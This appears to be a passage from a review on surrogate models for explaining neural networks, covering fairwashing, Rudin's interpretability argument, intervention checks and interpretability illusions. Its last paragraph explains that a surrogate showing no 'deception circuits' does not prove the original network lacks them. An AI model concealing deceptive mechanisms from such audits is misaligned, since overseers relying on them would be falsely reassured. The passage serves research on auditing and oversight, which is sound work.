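A surrogate may still be one of the few tools available to auditors, journalists and defendants, who often have to deal with a system that someone else built. They cannot replace the system, and, as Aïvodji and colleagues note in *Fairwashing*, readable design requires the cooperation of whoever trains the model. But they should build the surrogate from their own queries instead of accepting the owner's, and the COMPAS dispute shows that even an independent surrogate can suggest the wrong reason.

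Surrogates can also reveal faults even when they are partly wrong. Rudin discusses a network for reading X-rays that used the word "portable", which appeared in the images and indicated the type of machine. She accepts that even an explanation of a black box would have exposed this. Bastani and colleagues' diabetes tree similarly suggested a problem, which they then confirmed in the original model and the patients' records. Checking a false alarm from such a tree takes some time, but false reassurance could leave a dangerous model in use.

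On some tasks, readable models are much less accurate than neural networks, as Frosst and Hinton's distilled tree was on printed letters. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that designers can build some interpretability into these networks without losing accuracy. In 2018, Rudin had not found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box, but accepted that one might exist. Readable models can also take more computation and expert time to build, which Rudin considers worthwhile when mistakes have serious consequences.

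The power-grid tree fits Rudin's position well if it replaces the network. Its tests would then be the actual reasons for the controller's actions, and the network's use of different features would no longer matter. Dmitruka and Freivalds recommend treating the network as a tool for training the tree, though they say the tree would need separate safety checks.

### Checks that go beyond agreement

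One check is to change a single input feature, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the teacher and the surrogate respond in the same way. In the two-feature example, the models give different outputs when x₁ is set to 1 and x₂ to −1.

In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so their heights are correlated. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a network that easily beat the opponent but could not return the ball once the researchers hid the opponent from view. Maps of the parts of the screen that mattered to the network had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that the network was aiming past its opponent. A tree that tested only the ball's position might have imitated this network well in normal games, but it would have kept returning the ball when the opponent was hidden.

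Permutation importance is also a form of intervention, because shuffling a feature breaks its correlation with the others. Shuffling x₂ in the two-feature example changes the teacher's output half the time and never changes the surrogate's. Comparing permutation importance can therefore distinguish two models that agree on all the real data. However, shuffling can create inputs that could never occur, and a network's outputs for them may be arbitrary.

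The importance measures need testing too. Monke and colleagues point out that a network and its exact tree compute the same function, so a sound measure should give both the same result.

Another check is to compare the surrogate with the original network on data that differ from those used to build the surrogate. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close brackets of 20 types nested up to ten deep. They simplified the vectors that determine which earlier brackets the transformer attends to, either by reducing them to a few dimensions or by grouping them into clusters, as in automaton extraction. With four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect,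 but the simplified model often differed from it.

A different simplification, which put all the attention on one bracket, had the opposite effect. It matched the original except on more deeply nested sequences, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better. A simplified model can therefore understate or overstate how well a network handles new situations. Friedman and colleagues found a similar loss of fidelity when they trained transformers on Java code and tested them on other programming languages. Eshbaugh's linear surrogate also matched its network much less closely on low-income cases outside its training range.

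*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) studies the use of open language models as surrogates to explain closed ones, whose weights outsiders cannot inspect. It found that two models can make similar predictions, or have similar internal mechanisms, even though their outputs depend on the input in different ways. The paper recommends validating a surrogate for the specific kind of analysis a researcher plans to do.

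The risk is greatest when someone uses a surrogate to show that a network lacks a dangerous mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, gives the example of searching a surrogate for "deception circuits" and finding none. The network could still contain them, because it may compute the same outputs differently. The review suggests testing whether the surrogate's mechanisms correspond causally to the network's, and training surrogates so that they do. It also suggests looking for a mathematical limit on how much the internal computations of two closely matched models can differ. Matching outputs alone cannot provide such a limit, since the surrogate in the two-feature example matches its teacher perfectly without using the same feature.
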